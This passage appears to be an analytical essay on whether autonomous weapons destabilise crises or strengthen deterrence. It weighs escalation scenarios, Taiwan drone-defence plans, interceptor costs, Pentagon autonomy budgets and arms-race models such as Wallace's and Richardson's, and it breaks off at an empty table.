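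Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example from Amazon, where the price of an out-of-print biology textbook climbed to $23.7 million in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's program set its price slightly below a second seller's, whose program set its price about 27% above the first's. Each rule makes some sense by itself, but together they raised the price by more than a quarter in every round. Trading programs also played a part in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which ended after automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can impose such a halt on two rival states the way an exchange can on all its traders.

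The comparison with trading is limited because a trading program exists to trade, whereas an engineer can design a weapon to hold its fire when in doubt. Two parts of Altmann and Sauer's argument also conflict. They expect swarms of cheap, disposable drones, yet they also expect each side to fire early to avoid losing its swarm, even though a commander who lost a hundred such drones would not have lost much. They could reply that the drones may protect something more valuable, since a fleet that loses its protective screen may lose its ships soon afterward. If so, the pressure to fire depends on what the swarm protects, and it would be much weaker for drones patrolling an empty stretch of sea.

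The Cold War comparison is weaker. A false warning of nuclear attack forced a leader to choose between launching warheads and possibly losing them. If drones fight by mistake, the two governments still have to decide whether to go to war over the wreckage, and they may have hours or days to do so. The comparison is stronger when the drones threaten something leaders consider vital, such as a capital's command posts or the forces that would retaliate after a nuclear attack.

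Altmann and Sauer also fear deliberate surprise attacks. Sending machines puts no soldiers at risk, which makes an attack politically easier, especially in a democracy. The machines may be cheap, and a swarm that arrives from many directions at once is hard to stop. A small drone carries only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to kill a political leader or disable an antenna. They concede that none of these advantages would be radically new on its own (a state is not necessarily more likely to use a weapon because it is cheap). They also say that their escalation mechanisms would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons. Their argument therefore applies mainly to well-armed rivals, and much less to a strong state that attacks a weak one.

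Haas describes another way a crisis could escalate. Autonomous aircraft are easier to destroy at their base than after they have taken off and begun to act on their own, so a rival may want to strike them before their owner activates them. The owner knows this and has a reason to activate them early, which may lead the rival to activate its own. But Haas concludes that the weapons "need not provide any clear-cut first-move advantages" and that none of the dangers he describes is new.

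### Laird's case of the United States and Russia

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), defence researcher Burgess Laird applied the pessimistic argument to two rivals. Like Altmann and Sauer, he fears that a state facing machine-speed weapons would feel pressure to strike first. He also fears that fighting could move too fast for leaders to exchange messages and look for a way out.

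Laird's most concrete example is a war in the Baltics around 2030. Russia has invaded, and NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO sees this as an ordinary step in driving out the invaders, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it and use nuclear weapons while it still could. Autonomy is not essential to this example, since cruise missiles could hit the same sites, and he says that Russia already sees American precision weapons as a threat of this kind.

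Autonomy matters more to his point about signals. A government may reduce its attacks to show that it is willing to talk. A human commander might understand the lull, or at least ask a superior about it. A swarm instructed to exploit every opportunity might attack harder.

Laird's commentary also weakens the first half of the pessimistic argument. He expected Russia to rely on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles rather than match American autonomous weapons, because its budget was too tight and it seldom answered an American advantage in kind. That response could still be part of an arms race, but not one in which one side's drones lead directly to the other's. The war in Ukraine has since changed Russia's priorities, as the V2U drone suggests. According to *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, another RAND study, from July 2025, found that the net effect of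 military AI in general "may tend toward strengthening rather than eroding international stability".

### Leys's submersibles and other crises

Leys worked through five imaginary crises. One shows how a loss of control could restart a war even when speed plays no part. An autonomous American aircraft identifies a Chinese air defence radar as hostile and attacks it. Both machines are destroyed, so nobody can recover the records showing why each acted as it did. The two countries blame each other and start fighting. Within days, each has destroyed much of the other's satellite communications and command network in the Pacific.

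Before losing contact, the United States has sent a few stealthy submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, but one submersible cannot receive the news and sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the others until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

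Leys uses the case to illustrate Schelling's point that a threat must come with an assurance. China has little reason to stop fighting if the United States cannot promise that its attacks will stop. Engineers could reduce the problem by making the submersibles shut down after, say, ten days, but a Chinese admiral who learned of the limit could keep the fleet in port until then. Haas notes that crewed submarines pose similar risks. He cites the British submarine that sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in 1982, though that is an awkward example because the British government had approved the attack.

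Some of Leys's other crises turn out better. In one, a Chinese drone harasses an American patrol over disputed islands, and an autonomous aircraft rams the drone to protect a piloted F-35. Nobody dies, so neither government faces much public demand for revenge. But because patrols now risk fewer lives, both governments send more. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises of this type more likely but less dangerous. In another crisis, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet with politicians on board, and Russia blames the targeting software. Turkey demands American military action, but the possibility of a malfunction gives Washington an excuse to seek a diplomatic solution. The excuse may fail if the public holds Russia responsible anyway.

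Autonomous weapons might also start an arms race by making an ally doubt a promise of protection. American soldiers stationed in South Korea make the US promise to defend the country more believable, because an American president could hardly ignore their deaths. If robot sentries replaced the soldiers, South Korea might trust the promise less and build up its own forces, perhaps including nuclear weapons.

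Leys offers these scenarios as illustrations and does not estimate how likely they are, but they suggest that autonomy does not always push a crisis in the same direction. Commanders can keep a weapon out of a crisis much more easily if it stays in contact with them and fights near the border than if it operates alone at sea.

### What has happened since 2017

Sauer is still concerned about escalation but has changed some of his related arguments. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) preferred "diffusion" to "proliferation" because autonomous technology spreads from many sources, unlike nuclear technology, which spreads from a few. He also defined autonomy by what a weapon does, and so accepted that weapons able to select and attack targets already existed, including the Harpy and the Phalanx.

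This makes the 2017 argument harder to defend, because Sauer can no longer dismiss the long record of such weapons by calling them merely automatic. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* adds mines to that record. Sauer could answer that each of these weapons does only one narrow job, so none gives anyone a general advantage in speed. That is plausible, but it implies that a race should start only when autonomous weapons become good enough at many jobs, and the 2017 article does not specify how good that is.

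By 2024 Sauer was defending one use of autonomy, in anti-tank mines. *An Ethical Mine Field?* (Sauer 2024) discusses a German mine that fires when a vehicle presses on a fibre-optic cable. A heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre could set it off. A mine that also checked for a tank's shape, heat and sound would make fewer mistakes, and its operator could switch it off from a distance. Sauer now called a blanket ban, which he had favoured in 2017, "impossible", because autonomy is a feature that many kinds of weapon can have. But he still wanted a binding rule on human control, and he still worried about flash wars, which are hypothetical conflicts that start or grow when automated systems react to each other before people can intervene. Sauer's *List of Publications* includes a July 2026 article, written with Vanessa Vohs, whose title begins "Bye bye, human in the loop" and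 welcomes new rules for weapon autonomy. These positions are consistent with his fear of swarms, because a mine that waits beside a road is very different from a swarm.

The prediction that autonomous weapons would spread has proved largely accurate. In 2017, the United States and Israel led the field. A Turkish drone, the Kargu, was then involved in a disputed attack in Libya that Blätter (2021), citing the United Nations, described as the first of its kind. Heller (2023) found it unclear whether two drones used in Ukraine, the Lancet and the Punisher, had ever operated fully autonomously. More recently, Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* described autonomous weapons as causing daily casualties in Ukraine, and the Finnish research institute FIIA called Ukraine and Gaza testing grounds for them. Altmann and Sauer also feared that terrorist groups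 would obtain autonomous weapons, but there is less evidence that this has happened.

They were less accurate about the motive. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals heavily, so a drone that can finish its attack after losing contact is valuable even if it reacts no faster than a human pilot. They correctly predicted that the control link would be a weakness, but the main reason is that enemies can cut it, which they had treated as the smaller problem.

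Russia and Ukraine have also copied each other's drones quickly. This shows how fast the technology can spread between enemies, but armies at war copy almost anything that works. It is much weaker evidence of how rivals behave in peacetime, which trends in military spending would show better. The war is also no test of the prediction about crises, because Russia invaded before either side used such weapons in large numbers.

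## The case that autonomous weapons strengthen deterrence

Ukraine had few drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, but drones have since helped its smaller army hold off Russia's for more than four years. Some American officials and analysts conclude that a state with enough drones in advance might never have to fight. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, promised a defence that "renders aggression infeasible, escalation unattractive, and conflict unbearable" in his written statement to the Senate, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (2026). He wrote that cheap, massed and often autonomous systems raise the cost of an assault. He also wrote that they leave less time to make decisions, which is what the pessimists fear.

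### Denying a quick victory

Paparo believes that China wants "a short, sharp war" over Taiwan, to complete the conquest before other countries can respond, according to The Washington Times (2024). He said in 2024 that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones, turning it into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, had launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, for similar reasons in 2023. According to VOA, she wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "Today is not the day".

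*Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) develops the idea into a plan that Taiwan could carry out alone. Long-range drones, drone boats, underwater drones and cruise missiles would attack the invasion fleet when it was between 80 and 40 kilometres from the coast. From 40 to 5 kilometres, mines would slow the landing craft while salvos of 15 to 20 drones hit them from several directions. Landing craft need about ten minutes to cover the last five kilometres, where soldiers on shore could see them and attack with short-range drones and rockets. Troops who reached the beach would face mines at its few exits and more drones overhead.

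Taiwan could greatly reduce the number of Chinese troops that land without sinking the whole fleet. By one estimate, the Chinese navy can carry 19,000 troops in a single trip. Landing about 150,000, roughly as many as the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy, would take eight trips. If Taiwan disabled 30% of the remaining ships on each crossing before they unloaded, those eight trips would land only about 42,000, because a ship disabled on one crossing misses all the later ones. China would also use civilian ships, so it could land more, but losses among those ships would reduce later crossings in the same way.

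Autonomy matters most far from shore. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to jam satellite navigation and radio links, so they propose long-range weapons that would attack any ship within a set area, which makes the weapons autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Many would hit decoys or minor vessels, but Pettyjohn and Campbell accept this because the weapons would not need a control link. Close to the beach, an operator could select a landing craft and let the drone follow it if the link failed, which makes the drone semi-autonomous.

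The plan depends on having enough weapons before the war and keeping them hidden through the opening bombardment. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that 100 long-range drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles, fired together, would damage about ten ships, while the drones alone would hit only two or three. Taiwan's recent purchase of 400 Harpoons is enough for eight such salvos, and China's navy has more than 140 major warships. Taiwan can make about 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and aims for 180,000 by 2028, while Ukraine makes about 200,000 a month.

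Wes Hutto, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that Taiwan will make the change. He argues that its armed forces buy fighter jets and submarines partly because sovereign states own such weapons. Taiwan's two main parties also disagree about whether China is a real threat, and voters who remember martial law may not want to live in a militarized society. He concludes that Taiwan still needs an American commitment, with or without the drones.

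China can build drones too. Paparo told senators in April 2026 that China wants a drone force to serve as "a vanguard of an assaulting force", but that large numbers of cheap, expendable weapons would favour the defender (Taipei Times, 2026). His argument is persuasive for a landing. Chinese drones could hunt Taiwan's launchers, but China would still have to send soldiers across the strait in ships to occupy Taipei. The argument is weaker for a blockade, in which Taiwan's own supply ships would have to cross water full of hostile drones.

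There is also little sign yet that the prospect of a hellscape has made Beijing less confident. In December 2026 Paparo said that China's confidence was increasing and that it had added more than 30 warships and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months (Altman 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). Paparo thinks the United States can do very little to deter the build-up but can still deter an attack. He may be right on both points, but a rival that responds to a denial strategy by building a larger fleet is also doing what the arms-race argument predicts.

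### Absorbing the first blow

Automated defences could make a surprise attack less rewarding. Suppose a salvo of 100 missiles would destroy 80 of a state's 100 launchers. Its rival has a strong reason to fire first, and the state has a strong reason to fire before it loses its launchers. If automated defences stop nine missiles in ten, the salvo destroys about eight launchers, and both governments have less reason to fire first. People cannot direct such a defence shot by shot. Paparo called AI-enabled fire control "critical" for engaging fast, manoeuvring missiles.

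Better information might also strengthen deterrence, because a government that can tell an exercise from an attack has less reason to shoot early. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that algorithms that reduce uncertainty "are likely to support deterrence", and that pessimists often overlook this.

A defence can absorb a first attack only if it does not run out of ammunition. In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which replied with missiles and drones across the region. Horowitz and Kahn report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that by March 2, shortly after the war began, the United Arab Emirates had counted 174 ballistic missiles, 8 cruise missiles and 689 drones aimed at it. Lockheed had produced only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025. Ukraine's experience suggests that defenders can stop up to 80% of a drone barrage, but even at that rate, 100 out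 of 500 drones would still hit.

Pettyjohn and Campbell advise Taiwan to hide, scatter and harden its forces, because they do not expect it to shoot down most of China's opening salvo. Taiwan would save its air defence missiles for when its own troops need to attack the fleet. Under this plan, the most detailed one for Taiwan, the force survives the first strike mainly because China cannot find it. Small drones suit the plan because they fit in an ordinary-looking pickup truck.

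Defences can also protect an aggressor. Suppose two rivals have 100 attack drones each, and a surprise strike by either would destroy 60 of the other's on the ground. Without defences, the side that strikes first still faces retaliation by the remaining 40. If it has defences that can shoot down 50, it can stop all of them, so it no longer faces the threat of punishment. The same defences make waiting safer, but if the other side attacks first with all 100, 50 still get through.

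The effect on deterrence depends largely on what the defences protect. Guns around the drones' own bases would strengthen deterrence because more drones would survive to retaliate, while guns around the capital would mainly protect the government from retaliation for its own attack. A rival may find it hard to tell which purpose its neighbour intends, especially if the guns are on trucks and can be moved.

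### Losing machines instead of crews

Losing a drone leaves no grieving families or captured pilot, so neither government in Leys's crisis over disputed islands faced much demand for revenge. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) notes that replacing people with machines could change how armed forces that place a high value on human life think about escalation. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has used war games to study whether this happens.

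This works only if a state loses little more than money when it loses the machine. If a drone is a state's only means of watching for an attack, losing it could alarm the government more than losing a pilot. The restraint also applies only to the side that loses machines. If Taiwan's drones sank ships carrying Chinese sailors and soldiers, Beijing would have no more reason for restraint than if crewed weapons had killed them.

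Sacks is more worried about the opposite effect, that governments may take more risks with machines, which Leys's crisis also illustrates. Suppose a state flies 10 crewed patrols a year near a disputed island, and each has a 2% chance of starting a serious crisis, for an average of 0.2 crises a year. Switching to drones might cut the chance per patrol to 0.5%, but if the state then sends 50 patrols a year because no pilot is at risk, the average rises to 0.25. The rival may also be quicker to shoot at a drone, knowing that nobody will die. Whether uncrewed patrols make a region safer therefore depends on how many more of them governments send, which can't be determined from the argument about individual losses.

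Replacing soldiers with robots, whose loss matters less, also weakens an older form of deterrence. Glenn Snyder compared troops stationed abroad to a plate-glass window that an attacker has to break, setting off a response. Leys's example of South Korea suggested that robots would be a much less convincing deterrent in this role, unless they could start the response themselves.

### Threats that are hard to call off

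A government may promise to fight for an island but back down once a rival has landed there, because fighting would then be worse for it than giving up the island. Its rival can foresee this. Cold War strategists illustrated the remedy with two drivers heading straight at each other. If one throws his steering wheel out of the window and the other sees him do it, the other has to swerve. An autonomous weapon that fires on any warship crossing a line could make a government's threat more credible in the same way, because no official who might back down has to give the order.

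Suppose the rival gains 10 from taking the island unopposed and loses 40 if it meets resistance. It attacks if it puts the chance of resistance below 20%. It would therefore attack if it thought the government had a 10% chance of fighting, but not if it faced autonomous weapons with a 90% chance of opening fire.

Sacks examines this idea with an imaginary naval blockade. The defender has permanently switched its uncrewed ships to autonomous mode and has tried to warn the approaching enemy that the ships will attack any vessel that comes too close. The result depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the enemy has understood the warning.

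| | The enemy understands the warning | The enemy does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons are predictable** | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know what crossing the line will do | Single-side uncertainty: the enemy may cross because it doubts the weapons |
| **The weapons are unpredictable** | Tripwire bluff: deterrence lasts until the enemy learns the truth | Brinkmanship deterrence: neither side knows what will happen |

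Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of the four and recommends testing the weapons openly to achieve it. But a rival cannot see the software. A public test proves that a weapon can fire by itself, but not that its owner has left it in that mode. The owner may well have switched that mode off for fear that the weapon would sink a fishing boat by mistake.

The owner could let the rival inspect the code, but this would help the rival defeat the weapon. The owner could also remove the off switch, but then it could not honour a ceasefire, as happens to the American government in Leys's story of the submersibles. Sacks recognises the conflict between openness and secrecy but still thinks states should reveal more. Players in a CSIS crisis exercise also wanted both sides to know more about each other's AI.

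An automated threat may still deter a rival that only partly believes it. In the example above, suppose the rival is unsure whether the weapons are switched on, and thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the government would fight if they are off. It stays at home as long as it puts the chance that they are on above one in eight. But if it values the island at 40 instead of 10, that chance has to exceed one half. Automated threats therefore deter a rival that places little value on the prize much more easily than one that badly wants it, as China wants Taiwan.

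Simple weapons such as sea mines can overcome the visibility problem because everyone knows what they do. A captain who hears that a navy has mined a strait does not need to inspect a mine before turning back. A more discriminating weapon has no such reputation. A rival could also test it by sending a fishing boat across the line first. If the weapon fires, the defender has killed civilians, and if it does not, the rival has learned something about its rules for firing.

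### Whether cheap drones favour attack or defence

Denial works best when stopping an attack costs less than mounting one, and automated defences can absorb a first strike only if they do not cost far more than the weapons they shoot down. Both effects therefore depend on the offence-defence balance, which Jervis suggested measuring by how many dollars a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If the figure is less than one, two states that fear each other can both make themselves safe. If it is more than one, each has a reason to build more than the other and to strike first in a crisis.

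Jervis called a world "doubly dangerous" if attack has the advantage and defensive weapons look like offensive ones. Sacks thinks the secrecy around American and Chinese autonomous weapons, together with the rewards for moving first, puts the two countries in that world. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up competition in military AI. They think the effect of those wars on the risk of great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

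In recent analyses of ground fighting, drones mostly favour the defender. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that drones over the front in Ukraine have made offensives "incredibly difficult and costly". Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones challenge the long-standing principle of concentrating forces. Attackers generally need to concentrate their forces to break through, and an invader cannot avoid doing so when landing on a few narrow beaches.

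The attacker has had the advantage at long range. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in March 2026 that shooting down a drone like Iran's Shahed often costs 5 to 100 times as much as firing one. A Shahed costs about $35,000 and an advanced Patriot interceptor about $4 million. At those prices, the 689 drones aimed at the Emirates would have cost Iran about $24 million, and firing one Patriot at each would have cost $2.8 billion. The comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because a Patriot that saves an expensive radar is worth its price. But Iranian drones reached such targets and damaged a $1.1 billion early warning radar in Qatar, according to the Hoover Institution.

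Cheaper interceptors could change this quickly. The United States rushed 10,000 Merops interceptor drones to the Middle East at about $14,000 each, according to Axios' *Cheap drones transform global battlefield* (2026). Firing two at every drone aimed at the Emirates would have cost about $19 million, less than the drones themselves. The Pentagon said Iranian drone attacks had fallen 95% from their peak, but the drop does not show how well the interceptors worked, because American and Israeli aircraft were also bombing Iran's launch sites. Cheap interceptors of this kind also do not stop ballistic missiles.

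The two sets of findings are compatible because "attack" can mean seizing territory or destroying things. Cheap drones make territory harder to seize, since the invader has to move in the open, but they also make it easier to destroy expensive things that stay in one place. In June 2025 Ukraine, the defender in the war, used cheap drones for a surprise attack on five Russian air bases. Hanacek and Richards say in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* that Russia lost more than a third of its nuclear-capable bombers in one night, though American officials gave lower estimates.

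A state with many drones may therefore be harder to conquer but still have a lot to lose from a surprise attack. Around Taiwan, drones could discourage a landing but also give each side a reason to hit the other's ships in port and aircraft on the runway before they can move. That temptation will be weaker if both sides disperse their forces and buy cheap interceptors instead of continuing to rely on a few large bases.

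## Is an arms race in autonomous weapons under way?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that there was no arms race, at least in military AI as a whole. He applied Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states to increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because they are competing with each other and not because of domestic forces. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.

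Wallace quantified "abnormal" growth in military spending. Spending had historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 or 25%. At 4.5% a budget takes about 16 years to double, and at 20% it takes less than four.

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and interdependence but failed the one about spending. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Doubling that amount would have raised the budget by less than 1%, so it could hardly have pushed American spending into Wallace's range.

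But that arithmetic also means the test would miss a race in anything cheap. The 0.7% is a share, whereas Wallace's threshold concerns growth. A small programme can grow very fast and stay small. One that starts at $1 billion and grows by 50% a year reaches $11 billion after six years, still only about 1% of a trillion-dollar budget. Dreadnoughts cost so much that the race to build them showed up clearly in naval budgets. A million drones at $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, which the Pentagon could spend while barely changing its total budget. It therefore helps to look at spending on autonomy as well as the whole budget.

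### What the Pentagon has asked for

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own section in its budget request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. That was about 1.4% of the whole request, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) put at $848.3 billion in ordinary annual funding plus $113.3 billion from a special budget law.

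That is twice the share Scharre used, but the two figures measure different things. His covered all AI research, including work on office software. The 2026 figure covered machines, and $9.4 billion of it was for uncrewed aircraft, some of them remotely piloted. Some aren't weapons, such as the three MQ-25s in the Navy's plans, which refuel other aircraft in flight. A better sign of growth is that the Navy planned to raise its own spending in this area by about 70% in one year, from $3.1 billion to $5.3 billion.

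For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested far more, about $75 billion for drones and defences against them, or 5% of a $1.5 trillion total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of it, $54.6 billion, was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an increase of more than 24,000% from the $225.9 million the group had received the year before. The retired general David Petraeus called it the "largest single commitment to autonomous warfare in history", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026).

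The percentage is misleading because the $225.9 million paid for one small office, while the armed services bought most of their drones from other budgets. The 2027 request combines much of that spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it "consolidates" oversight and includes $53.6 billion "for all unmanned efforts", from buying the machines to maintaining them and training their crews. The $13.4 billion sought for autonomy in 2026 is a much closer comparison, and the 2027 request is four times as large.

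Even a fourfold increase overstates the change in any one year, because DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is less than $11 billion a year, which is below what the Pentagon sought for autonomy in 2026. If DAWG spent it within two years, the rate would be about $27 billion a year, or twice the 2026 figure. Officials had not yet decided how quickly to spend it.

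DAWG took over from Hicks's Replicator programme, which the Pentagon dissolved in late 2025. Replicator never had its own budget line, so officials had to keep moving money from other programmes, and Congress complained that it could not see the long-term costs. Many of the drones were unfinished or too expensive to make in large numbers, and the programme never obtained software that could direct big swarms of different types of drone. DAWG puts more effort into software that can run on any cheap airframe.

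### What Congress has paid for

Only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill through the Senate without opposition votes. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the Pentagon had put fast-changing technologies in the reconciliation request because it would have more freedom over when to spend the money.

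The gamble has failed so far. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 Republicans had given up hope of passing the $350 billion package. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. That includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG, less than 6% of what the Pentagon had sought for it through reconciliation. Congress had passed neither of the two main defence bills for 2027 when the Congressional Research Service reported on them, and the Senate committee's version is still a proposal.

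| Figure | What it covers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, fiscal 2020 | Estimated research on AI | 0.7% |
| $13.4 billion, requested for 2026 | Autonomy and autonomous systems | 1.4% |
| $54.6 billion, requested for 2027 | DAWG, mostly spendable over five years | 3.6% |
| $6.2 billion, Senate draft for 2027 | Drone and counter-drone systems highlighted by the committee | 0.6% |

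An arms race requires factories and contracts as well as large budget requests, and Congress has already provided some money for low-cost weapons. A reconciliation law of July 2025 gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion that it can commit until 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. Janes counted $15 billion of this for bringing low-cost weapons into production, including $1.4 billion to expand the small-drone industry. But almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money, and senators criticised the delay in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

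Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks DAWG could manage with much less money in its first year. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, that officials could ask for $10 billion now and "not really change their plan at all". The Senate's $3 billion would still be well short of that amount.

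The whole American budget comes closer to passing Wallace's test. The 2027 request, with reconciliation, would have been 42% larger than the 2026 budget. Without reconciliation, the Senate committee's $1,073 billion is about 12% more than the $962 billion requested for 2026, though the two totals don't cover exactly the same accounts. If inflation is 3%, the real increase is a little over 8%, which is between Wallace's normal range and his threshold. Autonomy explains little of the increase. The Senate draft has $47.2 billion for additional munitions, more than seven times the amount it highlights for drones, and Rogers said Venezuela and Iran had left a hole in the defence budget.

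The Pentagon could also move money within its budget. Emil Michael, its research chief, said in June 2026 that if reconciliation failed he would consider trading "exquisite weapons and systems" for cheap autonomous ones. If the Pentagon cancelled $20 billion of fighter jets and bought drones instead, a Chinese admiral would face a very different force. Wallace's test would not detect the change, because the total would stay the same.

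### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is also reorganising itself around these weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will be led by a four-star officer and have some of the powers of a separate armed service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to both buy drones and use them in the field, so that engineers can change them as soldiers learn what works.

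*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo directs officials to send the president their choice of commander by January 7 and to have the command operating by October 1, 2027. A new command of this type needs legislation, but the memo allows Hegseth to delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

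The command may matter more for a future race than one year's budget. Byron Callan, a defence analyst, observed that DAWG's programmes "don't employ a lot of people who vote", which gives few members of Congress a reason to protect them. But the Pentagon is now creating job categories and career paths in robotics, and a four-star commander will argue for the money every year. That could keep spending high even if China slowed down. Under Wallace's definition, such spending would count against calling the build-up an arms race, because the pressure would be coming from inside the United States.

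### Reacting to a rival or to the war in Ukraine

American officials have given different reasons for these programs. The Pentagon presented Replicator in 2023 as a way to counter China. When he and Hurst presented the 2027 request, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight "drone-on-drone" at scale, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Hegseth also cited Ukraine to justify the new command. The US command for Latin America wants DAWG's help against drug traffickers, which is unrelated to matching a rival's drones.

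These explanations overlap, because a planner who wants to defend Taiwan may study Ukraine to learn how. A planner who gives a speech about Ukraine may therefore also have China in mind. Still, the timing suggests that Ukraine and Iran did more than any particular Chinese drone to enlarge the American request. The Pentagon published the request weeks after the war with Iran began, when Iranian drones had just damaged some very expensive American radars.

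China publishes no figure for spending on autonomy. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, while its economy grew by around 5%. That budget growth is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. Many analysts think the official budget leaves out much military spending. Chinese interest in these weapons predates the war in Ukraine. Scharre cites Chinese writers on a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and one of his sources is a 2016 article by a scholar at an army college in Nanjing. The government's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligent" forms. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces displayed large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside fighters.

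None of this shows how much China is reacting to American drones. China wants to be able to take Taiwan, and drones would be useful for that even if the Pentagon had never started Replicator. China also has the world's largest civilian drone industry, which makes drones cheap for it to try. The best evidence of reaction is that Chinese military writers have followed American thinking closely for years. That shows where some of their ideas came from, but not whether the next American purchase will lead to a Chinese one.

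Russia and Ukraine do react quickly to each other. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia announced its own that December. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russian military spending rose by 38% in 2024, to $149 billion, and that Ukraine's equalled 34% of its GDP. Russia's increase is far above Wallace's threshold, but he was looking for contests that might lead to war, and these two states were already fighting one. Most of their spending would fall if the war ended, whatever drones the other side had.

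European governments are a better example of peacetime reaction. German military spending rose by 28% in 2024, by the same institute's estimate, mainly out of fear of Russia. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, the European Commission proposed a network of sensors and interceptors along the European Union's eastern side. The proposal is a direct response to a rival's drones, but it is mostly defensive. Governments are also spending heavily on tanks, shells and air defence missiles, so it would be odd to call the whole European build-up a race in autonomous weapons.

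Wars can speed up these programmes even when no two governments are racing each other. Kempkey and colleagues describe smaller wars as a test that shows every government which weapons work, and they believe that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. If an American general and a Chinese general both order more drones after watching the same video of one destroying a tank, their purchases look just like an arms race to an outside observer.

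### Richardson's model

A model by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, helps to separate these causes. Richardson was a Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War and wanted to know whether mathematics could explain how such wars came about. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of weapons that two states have. Richardson supposed that they change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

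d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first state's stock grows. The number *k* measures how strongly that state reacts to its rival's weapons, and *a* measures how strongly the cost of its own weapons holds it back. Richardson called *g* the state's grievance, which covers reasons for arming that would remain even if the rival had no weapons. The numbers *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding values for the second state.

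The build-up levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, so that restraint outweighs reaction. If *a* and *b* are 0.5, *k* and *l* are 0.3, and *g* and *h* are 1, the two states are identical, so their stocks stay equal and each grows at a rate of 0.3*x* − 0.5*x* + 1. Both sides stop when *x* reaches 5, where that rate is zero. If *k* and *l* rise to 0.6, the rate becomes 0.1*x* + 1, which is always positive and increases as the stocks grow, so the build-up continues without limit.

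| Years after starting from zero | Stock of each state if *k* = *l* = 0.3 | Stock of each state if *k* = *l* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
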